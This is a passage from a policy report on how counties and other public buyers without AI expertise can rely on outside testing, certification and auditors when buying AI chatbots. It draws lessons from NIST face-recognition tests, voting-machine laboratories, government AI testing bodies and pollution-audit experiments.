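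American counties may also turn to their state. Quinlan (2026), in *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*, describes guidance meant particularly for cities and counties without AI teams. Georgia itself buys some of its expertise, and hired the start-up Darwin AI to build statewide "guardrails", according to Rueter (2026), in *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*. Other states have less to offer. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey in which the association of state chief information officers found that many state AI leaders lack staff, funding and authority.

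### Two older test regimes

Inexpert buyers have relied on outside tests of complicated technology before. NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Developers send it their software, and NIST runs the software on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen, then publishes the results by developer name. Taxpayers fund the tests, so developers pay nothing and NIST does not depend on them for money.

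The basic task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The software gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold t. That can go wrong in two ways:

false match rate = share of pairs of different people that score t or more

false non-match rate = share of pairs of the same person that score below t

Raising the match threshold, t, reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a fair comparison of products fixes one rate and compares the other. For instance, an airport with no face-recognition expert can require that a product wrongly rejected fewer than 1 per cent of people in NIST's latest test, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. NIST sets no pass mark, so the airport still has to choose both rates.

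The published results also revealed a problem that few buyers could have measured themselves. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms at NIST for differences in accuracy between groups of people. False match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups, and were generally highest for East Asian and for West and East African faces, though some algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. A country choosing a system therefore has to look at results for people like its own residents, because the system ranked best overall may do worse on them.

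Results also change when the software is used outside the laboratory. In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and matching software on about 600 volunteers. The typical combination identified 93 per cent of people without masks, and the best identified nearly all of them. False alarms also increase with the number of comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, checking 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 people means 10 million comparisons and about 100 false alarms. The match threshold can also determine whether a system is fair. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that two police forces were using, it found no significant ethnic difference in false alarms at stricter thresholds, but more false alarms for Black people at looser ones.

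American counties have long relied on outside laboratories to test voting machines. Under a 2002 law, a federal commission accredits the laboratories, which check each system against published guidelines, and certifies the systems that pass. A county clerk can make certification a condition of bidding without understanding the machine's software. But the manufacturer pays the laboratory, and accreditation has not always guaranteed careful work. In 2006 the commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems under the previous arrangements. Ciber had not followed its own quality procedures and could not show that it had run all the required tests.

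A laboratory that checks a product against a list of requirements can miss security flaws that a skilled attacker would find. In 2007 California asked university researchers to attack voting systems from three manufacturers. The systems had already passed official testing, but the researchers found major flaws in all three.

Other faults arise only in local use. In November 2019, new voting machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, initially recorded 164 votes for a candidate for judge out of about 55,000 ballots. The manufacturer and the county had set up the machines badly, and the county's test before the election had missed the mistake. Officials corrected the result without a programmer by counting the paper ballots, which showed the candidate narrowly ahead. For a benefits chatbot, the nearest equivalent is having caseworkers mark a sample of its real answers by hand.

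Face recognition suits central testing because the task is the same everywhere, the two error rates mean the same to every buyer, and NIST can keep its photographs secret. Benefits advice is harder to test centrally because the right answer depends on the county and the date, but much of the advice follows state or national rules. A public laboratory could test chatbots on several thousand secret cases about one large programme, such as food assistance, and publish each chatbot's error rate. Counties would then need to test only what differs locally.

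### Public bodies that test AI models

The American body closest to this role is NIST's AI testing centre, which has had three names since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent head. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

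CAISI staff now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear the government might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. The lack of published reports affects a county more directly, since it can't base a contract award on results it can't read.

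The centre still works on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do, and the centre asked for comments on it in November 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models on it, using held-out questions. The models were typically right about half the time, and usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a dangerous use.

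This is useful to officials who worry about chemical weapons, but it doesn't help a county choose a benefits chatbot. The partnership's independence is also in question, because Scale sells testing to companies as well as governments, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The centre can reduce this risk if it keeps enough skilled staff to check a sample of Scale's work.

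Britain's AI Security Institute has more money, and it tests leading models for severe risks, often before release. But it relies on the developers' voluntary cooperation. When the British government set it up in 2023, it said that testing was not meant to designate any system as safe. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat a lack of worrying results as approval.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the software free the following year, so that companies can test their own AI systems and report the results. It has no pass mark, and when a vendor runs the tests, the vendor controls the evidence. In 2025 the AI Verify foundation paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found it harder than expected to decide what to test and to find suitable test data. This suggests that a county could buy the technical work from a testing firm, but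 its caseworkers would still have to explain which errors matter.

The table compares how far a buyer can use each body's work when awarding a contract.

| Body | What it tests | Test material | Who decides what passes | Use in an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face-recognition tests | Vendors' matching software | Secret photographs | The buyer | The tender can set a limit on a published error rate |
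| Voting-machine laboratories | Complete voting systems | Published guidelines | A federal commission | The tender can require certification |
| USAi | Leading language models | GSA's tests and an agency's own | GSA for the platform, then the agency | Federal agencies can compare models before choosing |
| CAISSI | Leading models, mainly for security risks | Partly secret questions | Nobody | Little, while it publishes no reports on models |
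| Britain's AI Security Institute | Leading models, for severe risks | Its own tests | Nobody | A bad result is a reason to question a vendor |
| AI Verify | Whatever system the user chooses | The user's | The user | Useful if the buyer or a tester it trusts runs the tests |

### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about safety with a certificate, most commonly one about security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether a company has suitable controls over things like who can open customers' files. The stronger version also examines whether the controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing information security, and FedRAMP approves the security of cloud services for federal use.

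These help a county that wants to protect residents' data but could not inspect a vendor's computers itself. None of them measures whether a chatbot gives correct answers.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, seems closer to what the county needs because it concerns AI, but it sets no maximum error rate. A company earns the certificate by having a system for managing AI, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. One certified company could accept 1 per cent wrong answers and another 10 per cent, provided that both follow a suitable process.

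A company with a certified quality system can still sell a substandard product. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for over a decade. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The European Union's highest court held in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A government office that accepts an AI management certificate as evidence that a system behaves safely relies on a similar check of the supplier's processes.

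The vendor chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that refuses too often may lose customers. Certification also favours big firms. A certificate that costs $50,000 adds $500 per customer for a vendor with 100 customers, but $10,000 for one with five. A county should therefore ask for certificates only where they provide information it needs, usually about security. It can easily check that a certificate is current and names the product on offer, since a vendor may hold one for a different service.

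### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can examine the actual system, but also has a reason to please whoever pays. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

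The auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the source of the money. But a group of counties could copy the whole arrangement. Each county would pay into a fund, the group would assign an auditor to each vendor, and a second auditor would repeat a tenth of the work.

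The access an auditor needs depends on the question. To measure accuracy, the auditor only has to use the chatbot as residents do, if the vendor's terms allow it. Checking an agent also requires its logs. Finding out whether the vendor trained a model on residents' data requires access to the vendor's systems, and perhaps the model developer's. Vendors may reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor. The contract should therefore give the county's auditor the same access as county staff and state how the auditor will protect trade secrets.

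Large buyers already purchase this sort of help. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, has a separate contract for testing and evaluation. GAO describes how the Air Force got expert help assessing technology for a chatbot through the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit. Both services have engineers who can supervise such advisers. These examples show that buyers can purchase advice and testing separately from the product, but not that a novice would get good value from doing so.

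### Whether a buyer must be competent to use an adviser

A county that can't judge a chatbot may not be able to judge an AI consultant either. Like AI, advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after buying it, and the least competent offices may choose the worst advisers. Veterans Affairs needed experts to choose between vendors, and choosing those experts could be as hard as choosing the vendor.

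The objection is strongest when a buyer has to find its own private adviser. It hardly applies to NIST's face tests, because no airport has to select NIST or supervise its work. Similarly, a state can appoint one tester for all its counties, so only one office has to choose well. The objection is also weaker when a county can check the adviser's work more easily than it could do the work itself.

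A county could check how well an auditor tests accuracy by giving the auditor a batch of chatbot answers that includes 20 that caseworkers know are wrong, and requiring the auditor to find at least 18. An auditor who spots 95 per cent of errors will pass about 92 per cent of the time, while one who spots only half will pass about once in 5,000 times. Caseworkers can prepare this check in a day. Security work is harder to check because nobody at the county can plant a realistic flaw, so it is safer to use a security tester that a more experienced government has already chosen and supervised.

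The Open Contracting Partnership tells procurement officers that they don't need to know everything and can bring in experts at the right moments. But officers still have to recognise when a decision needs an expert. An office also needs an employee who knows which wrong answers do the most harm, someone who can tell a failed test from an inconclusive one, and a manager willing to withhold payment. In a small county, one person could do most of this, with a colleague trained as a substitute.

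That minimum is enough for a ready-made chatbot that answers questions, but not for a custom system or an agent that can change case records. The adviser makes so many decisions in those purchases that the county needs someone who can follow the reasoning. Otherwise, it should wait until another government has bought and tested the product.

### One mistake for every buyer

Governments that rely on a shared expert also share the expert's mistakes. If 100 counties test the same chatbot separately and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, about ten will miss it. A more skilled central tester might have only a 2 per cent chance of missing it, which is much better on average. But if the central tester misses it, all 100 counties buy the faulty product, with no separate tests to alert them to the fault.

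Shared contract terms, such as those of the cooperative programme in Kim and Kesari's data, carry a similar risk. They also let vendors focus their objections on one text, as they did with GSA's clause. If every county wrote its own terms, vendors would have to win the same argument hundreds of times, but most counties would probably write worse terms than GSA's.

A few local tests would be a cheap safeguard. If five of the 100 counties each wrote their own questions, and each had an even chance of finding a fault the central tester had missed, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would find it. This assumes that the five work independently, so they should not copy the central tester's questions or answer key. A county that uses a shared contract should also check that the contract doesn't let the vendor keep test results confidential.
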